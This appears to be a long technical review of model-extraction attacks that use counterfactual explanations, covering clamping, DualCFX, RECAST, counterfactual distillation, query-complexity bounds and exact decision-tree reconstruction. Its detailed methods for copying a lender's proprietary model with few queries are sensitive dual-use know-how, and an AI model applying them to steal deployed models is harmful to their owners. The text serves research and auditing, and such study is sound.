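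They motivate clamping with a bound on how far two models can differ along the target's boundary. Suppose the models give equal probabilities at every counterfactual, every point of the boundary is within $\delta$ of a counterfactual, and their probabilities change by at most $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ per unit of distance. The models then differ by at most $(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\delta$ on the boundary. The clamping loss doesn't enforce equal probabilities at the counterfactuals, because it doesn't penalize any probability above $k$. The bound therefore explains why counterfactuals are good places to compare the models, but it doesn't guarantee the fidelity of a clamped surrogate.

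### How much clamping helps

In the main experiment, the attacker had 400 queries and received one-sided counterfactuals on four datasets, with the classes roughly balanced. The targets had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. The surrogates had either the same layers or an additional layer of five. The table gives the average fidelity over 100 runs, in percent, and the spread between runs.

| Dataset and surrogate | Held-out records: ordinary | Held-out records: clamped | Uniform inputs: ordinary | Uniform inputs: clamped |
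|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, same layers | 91 ± 3.2 | 94 ± 3.2 | 84 ± 3.2 | 91 ± 3.2 |
| Census, extra layer | 91 ± 4.5 | 94 ± 3.2 | 84 ± 3.2 | 90 ± 3.2 |
| COMPAS, same layers | 92 ± 3.2 | 96 ± 2.0 | 94 ± 1.7 | 96 ± 2.0 |
| COMPAS, extra layer | 91 ± 8.9 | 96 ± 3.2 | 94 ± 2.0 | 94 ± 8.9 |
| Credit default, same layers | 89 ± 8.9 | 99 ± 0.9 | 95 ± 2.2 | 96 ± 1.4 |
| Credit default, extra layer | 90 ± 7.7 | 97 ± 4.5 | 95 ± 2.2 | 95 ± 11.8 |
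| Home equity, same layers | 91 ± 4.7 | 96 ± 2.2 | 92 ± 2.8 | 94 ± 2.4 |
| Home equity, extra layer | 90 ± 7.4 | 95 ± 5.5 | 91 ± 3.3 | 93 ± 3.2 |

On held-out records, clamping raised fidelity by three to ten percentage points. The largest gain was on the credit-default data, where disagreement with the target fell from 11 percent to 1 percent. Clamping required no extra calls, since both methods used the same queries and counterfactuals.

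The spreads are probably standard deviations calculated from rounded variances. Ten of the 32 are exactly 3.2 points, the square root of a variance of 0.001, and 4.5, 8.9 and 11.8 points are the square roots of 0.002, 0.008 and 0.014. The rounding makes the spreads imprecise, but with 100 runs the gains on held-out records are too large to be noise.

On uniform inputs, the gains were smaller everywhere except on the census data, and there was no gain in two cases. One of those, the credit-default data with the extra layer, also had the largest spread in the table, with a standard deviation of 11.8 around an average of 95. Since fidelity can't exceed 100 percent, a minority of the surrogates must have been much worse than average, and an attacker who makes only one copy could end up with one of these.

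Clamping can also lower fidelity when the surrogate is larger than the target. In another experiment on COMPAS, the target had three hidden layers and the surrogate had four. With 100 queries, clamping raised fidelity on held-out records from 84 to 91 percent but lowered it on uniform inputs from 94 to 85 percent. Clamping constrains the surrogate less at the counterfactuals, so a larger network may fit poorly where it has no data. When the target was a random forest or a linear model, Dissanayake and Dutta found that clamping did at least as well as ordinary training. The effect of sparse, robust or otherwise altered counterfactuals on clamping matters mainly for defences, which a later section discusses.

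### Clamping compared with DualCFX

The two corrections need different services, so they are hard to compare fairly. Dissanayake and Dutta ran clamping twice, once with one-sided counterfactuals and once with all the data that DualCFX collects. The table shows fidelity on held-out records with 100 starting inputs.

| Dataset and architecture | Ordinary, two-sided | DualCFX | Clamping, one-sided | Clamping, DualCFX's data |
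|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, same | 95% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Credit default, different | 92% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Home equity, same | 94% | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| Home equity, different | 92% | 91% | 90% | 96% |

One-sided clamping did worse than DualCFX in every row, and on the home-equity data it also did worse than ordinary training with two-sided counterfactuals. It used much less data, half as many training points as DualCFX if half of the starting inputs are refusals.

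Under the same assumption, one-sided clamping with 200 starting inputs makes as many calls as DualCFX with 100, whether or not the service returns labels and explanations together. With 200 inputs, clamping reached 98, 96, 92 and 91 percent, in the order of the table. DualCFX still scored higher in three cases and tied in the fourth. An attacker therefore has little reason to use only half of the counterfactuals that a two-sided service provides.

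Given the same data as DualCFX, clamping did at least as well in every row, and five points better on the home-equity data when the architectures differed. This suggests that, with a two-sided service, it is best to collect DualCFX's data and train with the clamping loss.

Small differences between experiments mean little here. One-sided clamping scored 90 percent on the home-equity data in this comparison and 94 percent in another experiment with an apparently identical set-up. Dissanayake and Dutta warn that exact results vary with the data split, the starting weights and the counterfactual generator.

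### Working from a fixed set of explanations

An auditor may have only past decisions and no way to query the model again. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation, using labelled inputs from both classes and one-sided counterfactuals, all collected in advance. The paper describes clamping as needing online access, but clamping also works on a fixed collection and was run that way in the paper's own comparison.

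They argue that a small set of one-sided counterfactuals doesn't determine the boundary, because many different boundaries fit the same data and the counterfactuals may overshoot by unknown amounts. RECAST therefore treats counterfactuals as weak evidence about both classes. It builds a prototype for each class, a cloud of points partway between that class's inputs and the counterfactuals.

To define "partway", RECAST uses the Wasserstein distance $W_2$. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other. If $P_c$ is the cloud of inputs in class $c$ and $P_{\mathrm{cf}}$ the cloud of counterfactuals, the prototype $Q_c$ is the cloud that minimises

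$$(1-\lambda_c)\,W_2^2(Q_c, P_c) + \lambda_c\,W_2^2(Q_c, P_{\mathrm{cf}}).$$

The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how far the prototype moves towards the counterfactuals. RECAST uses $\lambda_c = B/(A+2B)$, where $A$ is the squared distance from the counterfactuals to class $c$ and $B$ is the squared distance to the other class, so the counterfactuals get more weight in the prototype of the class they are closer to. The surrogate then gives a new input the label of the nearer prototype.

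This last step makes the surrogate simpler than it looks. The squared Wasserstein distance from a single input $x$ to a prototype is the average squared distance from $x$ to the prototype's points, which equals

$$\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2 + V_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the prototype's mean and $V_c$ its total variance. When the rule compares the two prototypes, the $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel and only a linear function of $x$ remains. As written, RECAST's surrogate is a linear classifier, even if the target's boundary is curved. A linear classifier has few ways to overfit, which suits very small datasets, but it can't follow a curve however much data it gets. Zhao and colleagues report that, with enough labelled inputs, a standard model trained without any counterfactuals catches up.

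RECAST also makes little use of the fact that counterfactuals lie near the boundary. In the two one-feature examples above, it puts the boundary at 0.39 and 0.66, almost the same positions as labels alone give. Those examples use single points instead of the samples RECAST is designed for, so they are not a fair test of its overall performance.

In the main experiment, "query size 100" meant 100 inputs from each class plus counterfactuals for the refused inputs. The averages below are over ten runs with neural-network targets.

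| Dataset | Ordinary training | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 80.1% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | 41.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| Home equity | 42.7% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| California housing | 45.9% | 71.6% | 71.2% |

RECAST did best on three datasets and about as well as clamping on the fourth. It also did best with logistic-regression and decision-tree targets. But the results for the other methods are surprisingly poor. With two classes, a surrogate that agrees with the target 41.5 percent of the time would do better with all its labels reversed. Boundary shift could cause this if most of the reference set were refusals that the surrogate now approves. Yet with 100 queries in total, Dissanayake and Dutta reported 93 percent agreement for ordinary training and 96 for clamping on COMPAS, and 90 and 94 on the home-equity data. All four figures are higher than RECAST's on those datasets.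 The studies had different targets and may have prepared the data differently, but gaps of up to 50 points suggest that the comparison methods did not work properly in the newer experiment.

RECAST also left room for improvement on logistic regression, where its fidelity was between 79 and 91 percent, although one exact Euclidean counterfactual would reveal the model's straight boundary. The experiment's generator favoured sparse changes, so they would not have been perpendicular to the boundary.

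RECAST's clearest strength is its consistency across kinds of counterfactual. On the census data, its fidelity stayed between 91.0 and 92.3 percent with five different generators, while ordinary training ranged from 35.7 to 93.3 percent. Ordinary training was the best method with DiCE, however. RECAST also had the highest fidelity when Zhao and colleagues trained on Californian income data from 2018 and tested on people in Michigan in 2014. In two other tests, they added random noise to the reference inputs and measured fidelity on inputs where the target's score was within 0.05 of the threshold. RECAST lost less fidelity than the other methods in both tests, and the second result matters to an auditor who wants to examine borderline decisions.

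### Distilling language models with counterfactuals

Distillation trains one model, called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. The teacher's owner often does this to make a smaller, cheaper version, so distillation need not involve theft, but the training problem is similar. Hamman and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals reduce the number of examples a student needs for text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or a sentence is grammatical.

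The researchers got the counterfactuals from another language model, such as GPT-4o, rather than from an explanation service. They asked it to flip a text's label with as little change as possible, for instance by turning "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie", and kept the new text if it changed the teacher's label. An attacker could do the same with a service that returns only labels, using one query for each attempt.

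The student trained on half as many original texts as the baseline, plus one counterfactual for each. Both texts of a pair went into the same batch, as in DualCF. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the labels, which largely removes the cause of boundary shift. In the one-feature example, if the target is logistic with a steepness of 10, its approval probability is 0.7 percent at 0 and 55 percent at 0.52. A logistic student that matches both probabilities must put its boundary at 0.50, because a counterfactual with a probability of 55 percent is only just past the boundary.

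The experiments covered six datasets, with training sets of 8 to 512 texts. Results are averages over five runs. The main teacher was a DeBERTa model with about 100 million parameters, and the student had 44 million. The table shows accuracy under standard distillation.

| Dataset | 8 texts: originals only | 8 texts: with counterfactuals | 512 texts: originals only | 512 texts: with counterfactuals |
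|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.4% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 69.3% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 58.0% | 62.9% | 80.2% | 78.4% |

Counterfactuals helped most when there were very few texts, and with 512 they made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy on several datasets. With a Qwen teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion, the gain on the grammaticality task instead rose from 0.2 points with eight texts to six points with 128.

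When Hamman and colleagues removed the term that matches the teacher's probabilities, accuracy dropped substantially and the advantage of counterfactuals shrank. An attacker who sees only labels should therefore expect less benefit than the table shows. The students with counterfactuals also learned from texts written by a much larger language model, while the baseline students did not. Some of the improvement may come from those texts being good examples of the task, whether or not they lie near the teacher's boundary.

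The researchers also give a statistical argument for using points near the boundary. In logistic regression, a training example's information about the weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability. This is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.01 where the teacher assigns 99 percent probability to one class, so an example at the boundary gives roughly 25 times as much information if the inputs are otherwise similar. But this calculation assumes that each label is a random draw with probability $p$. A service that always returns the same label for the same input doesn't meet that assumption, so the factor of 25 doesn't apply directly to model stealing.

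These results all measure accuracy, not fidelity. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the approach to answering questions about a supplied text, where the teacher writes free-form answers. Such a teacher has no fixed set of labels, so it has no decision boundary in the usual sense. To measure fidelity, one would first have to define when two answers agree.

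## How the number of queries limits fidelity on curved boundaries

One counterfactual can reveal an entire straight boundary, but an attacker has to learn a curved one piece by piece. Experiments so far have measured the fidelity of particular copies after 100 or 400 queries, which doesn't guarantee the same fidelity for other models. Dissanayake and Dutta prove guarantees for a simpler kind of copy, which the attacker builds from flat pieces instead of training.

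### Enclosing the approved region with planes

Suppose the lender's approved region is convex, meaning that the target approves everyone who lies between two approved applicants. The attacker sends inputs that the target refuses and receives the closest counterfactual to each. Through each counterfactual, the attacker draws the plane perpendicular to the line from the query. This plane touches the boundary at the counterfactual, and because the approved region is convex, it lies entirely on one side of the plane. The copy approves applicants who are on the approved side of every plane and refuses everyone else.

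This copy never refuses anyone the target approves, but it wrongly approves people who fall in the gaps between the planes and the curved boundary.

For example, a model might take two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and approve inputs inside a disc of radius 0.4 in the middle of the unit square. Four evenly spaced tangent lines form a square around the disc, so the copy wrongly approves 13.7 percent of all possible inputs. With eight lines the error is 2.8 percent, and with sixteen it is 0.7 percent.

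The attacker can also connect the counterfactuals themselves to form a polygon. Because the approved region is convex, the target must approve everything inside this polygon. With eight counterfactuals, the attacker knows that the target approves 45.3 percent of the square and refuses 47.0 percent, and is unsure about the remaining 7.8 percent.

### Why extra features make progress so slow

For $d$ features and $n$ counterfactuals, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the expected fidelity of the polytope copy is

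$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Fid}] = 1-\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = O\!\left(n^{-2/(d-1)}\right).$$

The result assumes a convex approved region, a boundary with a continuous second derivative, exact closest counterfactuals, reference inputs drawn uniformly from the unit cube, and a large number of queries $n$. The attacker draws the queries independently from the refused region, so the counterfactuals are independent random points on the boundary. Böröczky and Reitzner (2004), in *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random circumscribed polytopes*, had already calculated how closely tangent planes at such points enclose a convex body. The expected surplus volume between the planes and the body is $\tau n^{-2/(d-1)}$ plus terms that shrink faster as $n$ grows, where $\tau$ depends on the boundary's shape and the dimension $d$. Since the cube has volume 1, this is also the expected error on uniform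 inputs.

*From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) explains the exponent. The boundary has $d-1$ dimensions, so $n$ planes divide it into patches whose diameter is proportional to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. A smooth surface bends away from its tangent plane in proportion to the square of the distance from the point of contact. The gap between plane and boundary is therefore proportional to $n^{-2/(d-1)}$.

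To halve the error, the attacker must multiply the number of queries by $2^{(d-1)/2}$. The table includes the feature counts for three of Dissanayake and Dutta's datasets.

| Features | Queries needed to halve the error | Queries needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 10 (home equity) | 23 times | 32,000 times |
| 11 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 14 (census) | 91 times | 3.2 million times |
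| 20 (COMPAS) | 724 times | 3.2 billion times |
| 21 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

These figures show only how fast the error falls. Without a value for $\tau$, nobody can use the theorem to work out how many queries give 95 percent fidelity.

Choosing the queries better would lower $\tau$ but not change the exponent. On a circle, when $n$ is large, randomly placed tangent lines leave about six times as much error as the same number of evenly spaced ones. An attacker could also move the planes slightly inwards, so that the copy wrongly approves fewer people but wrongly refuses some. Hoehner reports that the best polytopes of this kind can reduce the error by a factor that grows with the dimension, but the error still falls at the same rate as $n$ increases.

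The direction given by a counterfactual doesn't change the exponent either. A polytope whose corners are random boundary points approximates a smooth convex region at the same rate, and an attacker with only labels can find such points by repeated halving. Each point takes around ten labels, and somewhat more as the copy improves, because the points must be more precise. For this kind of target, counterfactuals therefore let an attacker find each boundary point with far fewer queries, but they don't remove the difficulty of having many features.

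Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, uses a similar idea. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a method by Castro and Nowak that splits the input space into cells and finds where the boundary crosses one line in each cell. It then extends each result across its cell, assuming that the boundary is smooth. In their setting, the best active strategy learns strictly faster than any strategy that relies on labels for randomly drawn examples.

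### When the refused region is the convex one

The attacker can use the same construction when the refused region is convex and the approved region surrounds it. The planes then enclose the refused region. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that the queries must be closer together to produce evenly spaced planes.

Moving queries outwards to the disc's boundary spreads them apart, while moving them inwards to it brings them closer together. When the disc is the approved region, two refused queries that are 0.5 from its centre and 0.01 apart have counterfactuals only 0.008 apart. When the disc is the refused region, two queries that are 0.04 from its centre and 0.01 apart have counterfactuals 0.1 apart.

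Denser queries don't always mean more queries, because the refused region may be small. If it is a perfect disc, $n$ random queries inside it give $n$ evenly distributed random points on its edge, as many as the attacker needs in the other case. Elongated regions are harder to copy. Suppose the refused region is an ellipse 0.8 long and 0.2 wide. A query on its long axis has the tip as its closest counterfactual only if it starts within 0.025 of the tip, because from further in, some point on the sides is closer. Few random queries therefore lead to the tip, although Hoehner notes that an efficient polytope has more faces where the boundary is more curved. For an approved ellipse the effect is the opposite, since refused queries from a wide area outside lead to the tip.

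Boundaries that bend both ways are even harder to copy. Neither region is an intersection of half-spaces, so even with many correct tangent planes, the attacker doesn't know how far each one applies. The polytope theorem doesn't cover this case. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that few models are guaranteed to have convex regions. One example they give is input-convex neural networks, which are built to have this property.

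### A counterfactual in every cell

For ReLU networks, Dissanayake and Dutta use the fact that the boundary consists of flat pieces instead of assuming convexity. They divide the unit cube into a grid of cells with side length $\varepsilon$ and assume that the boundary is flat inside each cell it crosses. This fails at the creases, but they assume that the grid is fine enough for cells with creases to be a negligible share. In a cell where the boundary is flat, one closest counterfactual determines the boundary there.

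Let $k$ be the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells has a catchment, the set of inputs whose closest counterfactual falls on the piece of boundary inside it. Let $v$ be the volume of the smallest catchment. A uniformly drawn query misses a given catchment with probability at most $1-v$, and $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability at most $(1-v)^n$. Adding this up over the $k$ cells gives

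$$P(\text{a counterfactual in every cell}) \ge 1 - k(1-v)^n.$$

The published proof equates the sum over cells with the probability that the attacker misses at least one cell. The sum is an upper bound on that probability, because the attacker can miss several cells at once, but the theorem requires only an upper bound.

With $k=100$ and $v=0.01$, the attacker needs 757 queries for a 95 percent guarantee. This is the most favourable case for 100 cells, because each query has one closest counterfactual, so the catchments can't overlap and the smallest can't exceed one hundredth of the cube. If the smallest catchment fills only 0.001 of the cube, the attacker needs 7,598 queries. A one-sided service also shrinks the catchments, because only refused inputs get counterfactuals.

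The guarantee can greatly overestimate the number of queries needed. For example, with ten features and cells of side 0.1, a flat boundary at right angles to one axis crosses a billion cells. Each has a catchment of one billionth of the cube, so the formula gives almost 24 billion queries. A single counterfactual would reveal the whole boundary, but the formula requires one in every cell, even when neighbouring cells contain parts of the same plane.

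The calculation also works if $k$ counts the flat pieces of the boundary instead of the cells. This gives much smaller numbers for a network with few pieces, but the attacker then has to work out where each piece ends. Dissanayake and Dutta cite evidence that trained ReLU networks have far fewer linear pieces than their size would allow. But they don't know $k$ or $v$ for real models, and an attacker deciding when to stop wouldn't know them either.

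A linear model has one piece. With two-sided counterfactuals, its catchment is the whole cube, so one query is enough. With one-sided counterfactuals, the catchment is the refused region, and $n$ uniform queries succeed with probability $1-(1-v)^n$, where $v$ is the volume of that region. If the target refuses 10 percent of the cube, 29 queries give a 95 percent chance of at least one refusal. If it refuses half, five are enough. An attacker who can guess an input the target will refuse, such as an applicant with no income and large debts, needs only one query.

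### If the counterfactual isn't the closest

The polytope and grid arguments both need the exact closest counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) examines Wachter and colleagues' formulation of this search. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximately optimal answer for simple neural networks, sums of decision trees or nearest-neighbour models with discrete inputs. This holds even if the permitted error grows exponentially with the size of the model. These are worst-case results, so a service may still find the best answer for many ordinary queries, but it can't guarantee doing so efficiently for all of them.

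If a counterfactual is inexact, the line from the query to it may not be perpendicular to the boundary, and the attacker's plane then cuts into the approved region. The polytope copy approves only people on the approved side of every plane, so one badly tilted plane can make it refuse many people whom the target approves. Adding more correct planes doesn't fix this.

Dissanayake and Dutta motivate clamping with a bound that requires the surrogate's probabilities to match the target's at the counterfactuals, though these needn't be the exact closest ones. At distance $\delta$ from a counterfactual, the two models' probabilities then differ by at most $(\gamma_m+\gamma_{\tilde m})\,\delta$, where $\gamma_m$ and $\gamma_{\tilde m}$ are the models' Lipschitz constants, the most that each model's probability can change per unit of distance.

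In the grid version, the farthest apart two points in a cell can be is its diagonal, $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. So with probability at least $1-k(1-v)^n$, every point $x$ in a cell that the boundary crosses satisfies

$$|m(x)-\tilde m(x)| \le \sqrt d\,(\gamma_m+\gamma_{\tilde m})\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $m$ and $\tilde m$ stand for the models' probabilities, not their labels.

Suppose both constants are 1 and every boundary point is within 0.05 of a counterfactual. The surrogate's probability must then be between 0.4 and 0.6 on the target's boundary, where the target's probability is 0.5. For two logistic models with a steepness of 20, both constants are 5, and the bound allows the surrogate's probability to be anything from 0 to 1. So the bound is least useful for the overconfident networks described earlier, unless the counterfactuals are very close together. It also doesn't limit the distance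 between the two boundaries, since a surrogate whose probability stays near 0.5 everywhere could satisfy the bound with its boundary far from the target's.

Without tangent directions, the bound improves even more slowly with $n$. With $d$ features, the attacker needs $2^{d-1}$ times as many counterfactuals to halve the distance between neighbouring ones on the boundary. That is 4 times as many with 3 features, 1,024 with 11, and about a million with 21.

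### Are smoother targets easier to copy?

The Lipschitz bound suggests that targets with smaller constants should be easier to copy, and Dissanayake and Dutta tested this. They trained targets with three hidden layers, varying the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and copied them with surrogates whose regularisation stayed fixed. They estimated each target's constant by multiplying the largest factors by which its layers can stretch an input. For a given number of queries, fidelity tended to be lower for targets with larger constants.

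The constant itself probably isn't the reason. If a provider doubled all the weights and the bias of the target's output neuron, the target's probabilities would change more sharply but its boundary wouldn't move. The labels and the exact closest counterfactuals would stay the same, so the attacker would train the same surrogate with the same fidelity. Stronger regularisation may also make the boundary straighter, which would explain the result better, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a straighter boundary from that of the constant.

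### Why a few hundred queries can still be enough

The polytope rate seems hard to reconcile with the experiments on tabular data. On the census data, which has 14 features, clamped surrogates disagreed with their targets on 19 percent of uniform inputs after 100 queries and on 9 percent after 400, in two experiments with the same architectures. At the polytope rate, halving the error would have taken 9,100 queries.

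The table compares errors at 100 and 200 queries, again measured on uniform inputs. Both target and surrogate had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. The last column gives the error expected at 200 queries if the error at 100 shrank at the polytope rate.

| Dataset | Error at 100 queries | Error at 200 queries | Predicted error at 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 19% | 13% | 17.1% |
| Home equity | 8% | 5% | 6.9% |
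| COMPAS | 5% | 4% | 4.6% |

The first two errors fell clearly faster than predicted. The COMPAS figures are rounded too coarsely to tell whether that error did too. Dissanayake and Dutta also plotted the error against the number of queries for the census and home-equity data and found that it fell faster than $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. They conclude that the theoretical rate is an upper bound on the error in practice. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because the surrogates were trained networks and the targets' regions were not necessarily convex.

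Part of the explanation is that the error can be small from the start even if it falls slowly, since $\tau$ can be small when the boundary is nearly flat. On COMPAS, 100 queries gave 96 percent fidelity on held-out records. If the polytope rate held from there, reaching 98 percent would take about 72,000 queries.

The number of features can also overstate the dimension of the problem. Suppose a target uses 20 features but its decision depends on only three weighted sums of them. Changes that leave all three sums the same don't affect the decision, so the closest counterfactuals never include them unless the search reaches the limit of a feature's range. The attacker then faces a three-dimensional problem, in which doubling the queries halves the error.

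The boundary of a ReLU target is made of flat pieces, so it isn't smooth. If the approved region is convex, the polytope copy becomes exact once every piece has received a counterfactual. The probability of having missed a piece falls exponentially with $n$, which is eventually faster than any power of $n$, but it can stay high until $n$ is very large if only a tiny fraction of queries produce counterfactuals on one of the pieces.

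We can only conjecture that these reasons account for the experimental results, because Dissanayake and Dutta don't report the curvature of their targets' boundaries, the number of flat pieces, or how many combinations of features mattered. Another plausible reason is that the surrogate resembled the target. The census network has only 521 weights and biases, and a surrogate of the same design can use what it learns in one region to predict the boundary in another. The polytope copy uses only convexity. Real applicants may also occupy a small part of the cube, which would help explain high fidelity on held-out records but not on uniform inputs.

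### The test on a sphere

To check the polytope theorem directly, Dissanayake and Dutta used a synthetic target that meets the theorem's main conditions. The approved region was the part of the unit cube within distance 1 of the corner $(1,1,\dots,1)$. They chose a spherical boundary because polytopes approximate spheres especially poorly, and compared the predicted and measured errors for several numbers of features. The measured error again fell faster than the theorem predicts.

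This agrees with the theorem as an upper bound but doesn't confirm the rate. A sphere is curved everywhere, so its error should eventually fall at the predicted rate and no faster. The steeper curves suggest that $n$ was still too small for the leading term to dominate.

The test is more informative about the slope of fidelity than about its level. With two features, the ball fills 79 percent of the square, but with ten it would fill only 0.25 percent of the cube, so a copy that refused everyone would have a fidelity of 99.75 percent without any queries.

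Theory for other models is incomplete. Otto and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers did not yet know how many queries complete extraction requires for many model classes. Dissanayake and Dutta leave models with more than two output classes to future work. A model with ten output classes can have up to 45 boundaries between pairs, and an attacker may never see some of them if the service returns only the nearest input of any other class. Decision trees are one nonlinear model class with guarantees of exact reconstruction.

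## Exact reconstruction of decision trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a fixed value. A lender's tree might compare an applicant's debt with 20 and, if the debt is lower, compare the income with 35. The last comparison leads to a leaf, which contains the decision. Each leaf covers a box, which is a range of values for every feature, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces parallel to the axes. Random forests, in which many trees vote on the label, have the same kind of boundary because a vote can change only when a feature crosses one of the fixed values. Any forest can also be rewritten as a single tree.

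Dissanayake and Dutta's Lipschitz guarantees don't cover decision trees and forests, because a tree's output jumps at the boundary instead of changing gradually. The Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA), which Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) present in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, has a stronger guarantee for these models. It produces a functionally equivalent copy, along with proof that the copy is complete. However, it requires more from the explanation service than attacks that train a surrogate do.

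### What a changed feature reveals

Khouna and colleagues use the term "split level" for a value at which the tree divides a feature. Suppose a counterfactual raises an applicant's income from 30 to 40, but the tree has no split level at 40. An income of 39.9 would then be on the same side of every split, so it would lead to the same decision with a smaller change, and the counterfactual wouldn't be the closest. Every feature that a closest counterfactual changes must therefore stop at a split level. (If the tree counts 40 itself as low, the counterfactual stops just above it.)

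This argument works for Euclidean distance and for the sum of absolute changes. If distance is measured by the largest single change, shrinking one of the smaller changes doesn't bring the counterfactual closer, so the attacker knows only that at least one changed feature is at a split level.

Sparse counterfactuals reveal little about the weights of a linear model, but they are no obstacle with trees and forests, because the attacker already knows that each piece of the boundary is parallel to the axes and needs to find only its position and extent. A single counterfactual gives the position but not the extent, since a split on income deep in the tree may apply only to applicants with low debt.

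### Closing one box at a time

TRA keeps a list of boxes that the attacker hasn't finished exploring. At the start, the list contains one box, the whole input space. The attacker then repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take the next box, query its centre, and ask for a counterfactual inside that box.
2. If there is one, cut the box at the new value of each changed feature and add the pieces to the list.
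3. If there is none, every input in the box has the same label as the centre. Close the box and make it a leaf of the copy.

Khouna and colleagues give an example with two classes and two features, each between 0 and 1. The attacker first queries the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the attacker cuts the square at $x_2 = 0.4$. In the upper box, the next counterfactual reveals a split at $x_1 = 0.7$.

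Their target has more splits than these two. If it had only these, and refused inputs with both $x_2 > 0.4$ and $x_1 \le 0.7$ while approving all others, the whole attack would take five queries.

| Query | Box searched | Counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | whole square | (0.5, 0.4) | cut at $x_2 = 0.4$ |
| (0.5, 0.7) | $x_2 > 0.4$ | just past (0.7, 0.7) | cut at $x_1 = 0.7$ |
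| (0.5, 0.2) | $x_2 \le 0.4$ | none | close as "approve" |
| (0.35, 0.7) | $x_2 > 0.4$, $x_1 \le 0.7$ | none | close as "refuse" |
| (0.85, 0.7) | $x_2 > 0.4$, $x_1 > 0.7$ | none | close as "approve" |

The third query shows why the attacker has to confine the search. In the whole square, the closest counterfactual of (0.5, 0.2) is just above the boundary at 0.4, which the attacker has already found. The lower box contains no counterfactual, so the attacker learns from this one query that every input in the box has the same label as (0.5, 0.2).

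An attacker who runs out of queries early still has a usable copy. After each cut, TRA assigns the query's label to the piece containing the query and the counterfactual's label to the other piece. In the example, the copy after one query refuses everything above 0.4 and approves everything below, so it is wrong only in the upper right corner and has a fidelity of 82 percent on uniform inputs. After two queries the copy is perfect, but the attacker needs the remaining three queries to confirm this. These intermediate copies depend on the order in which the attacker takes boxes from the list. Khouna and colleagues take the oldest box first, which spreads the exploration evenly over the input space.

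### How the cost grows with splits and features

When a counterfactual changes one feature, the attacker cuts one box into two. A copy with $N$ boxes therefore takes $N-1$ queries that find a counterfactual and $N$ that find none, or $2N-1$ in total. $N$ can be much larger than the number of leaves in the target, because TRA may cut through a leaf that the target leaves whole. In the worst case, the cuts form a complete grid. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ split levels, and the $m$ features have $n$ split levels between them, then

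$$N \le \prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1) \le \left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)^m.$$

If a target's labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, any attacker has to check every cell of the grid.

The table shows the worst case for a target with 20 split levels, depending on how many features they are spread over.

| Features with splits | Split levels on each | Worst-case queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 |
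| 2 | 10 | 241 |
| 4 | 5 | 2,591 |
| 10 | 2 | 118,097 |
| 20 | 1 | 2,097,151 |

Doubling the number of split levels to 40 raises the worst case to 881 queries with two features and to about 7 billion with 20 features. Features that the target never splits on don't increase the worst case, so a tree that uses four of its 40 inputs is no harder to copy than one that has only four.

### Comparing the attacker with someone who knows the tree

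A high worst-case query count can mean that the attack is inefficient or that the target is complicated. To separate the two, Khouna and colleagues use competitive analysis, a method for problems in which someone has to act before knowing the whole situation. For a robot mapping an unfamiliar building, the method compares its route with the best route for a robot that already has the map. For model extraction, it compares the attacker with an imaginary one who already knows the tree and only has to verify it. An attack is $c$-competitive if it never takes more than $c$ times as many queries as this imaginary attacker.

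For example, a lender might use two features with one split level each. It refuses applicants with $x_2 > 0.7$, approves the rest if $x_1 > 0.6$, and sends everyone else to a human reviewer. TRA starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the answer is "review". The split at $x_1 = 0.6$ is closer than the one at $x_2 = 0.7$, so the attacker cuts the square at $x_1 = 0.6$. Both halves contain the boundary at $x_2 = 0.7$, so the attacker has to find it once in each. Finding the splits therefore takes three queries, and four closing queries bring the total to seven.

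Someone who knows the tree would start with a query closer to $x_2 = 0.7$, such as (0.3, 0.65). The upper box is then all "refuse" and needs no further cuts. They would need two queries to find the two splits and three to close the boxes, so the ratio is 7/5. The example depends on having three classes. If the lender only approved or refused, one half of TRA's first cut would have a single label, and TRA would also need five queries.

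For $n$ split levels, this way of counting gives the imaginary attacker $2n+1$ queries in the most favourable case, so TRA's competitive ratio is

$$\frac{2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

In their conference slides of October 2025, Khouna and colleagues have $n+1$ in the denominator, which changes the ratio in the example to 7/3. The smaller denominator fits the idea of verification better, because someone who already knows the tree doesn't need to find the splits. They can ask for a counterfactual inside each of the three leaves, and three answers of "none", together with the labels, confirm the whole tree.

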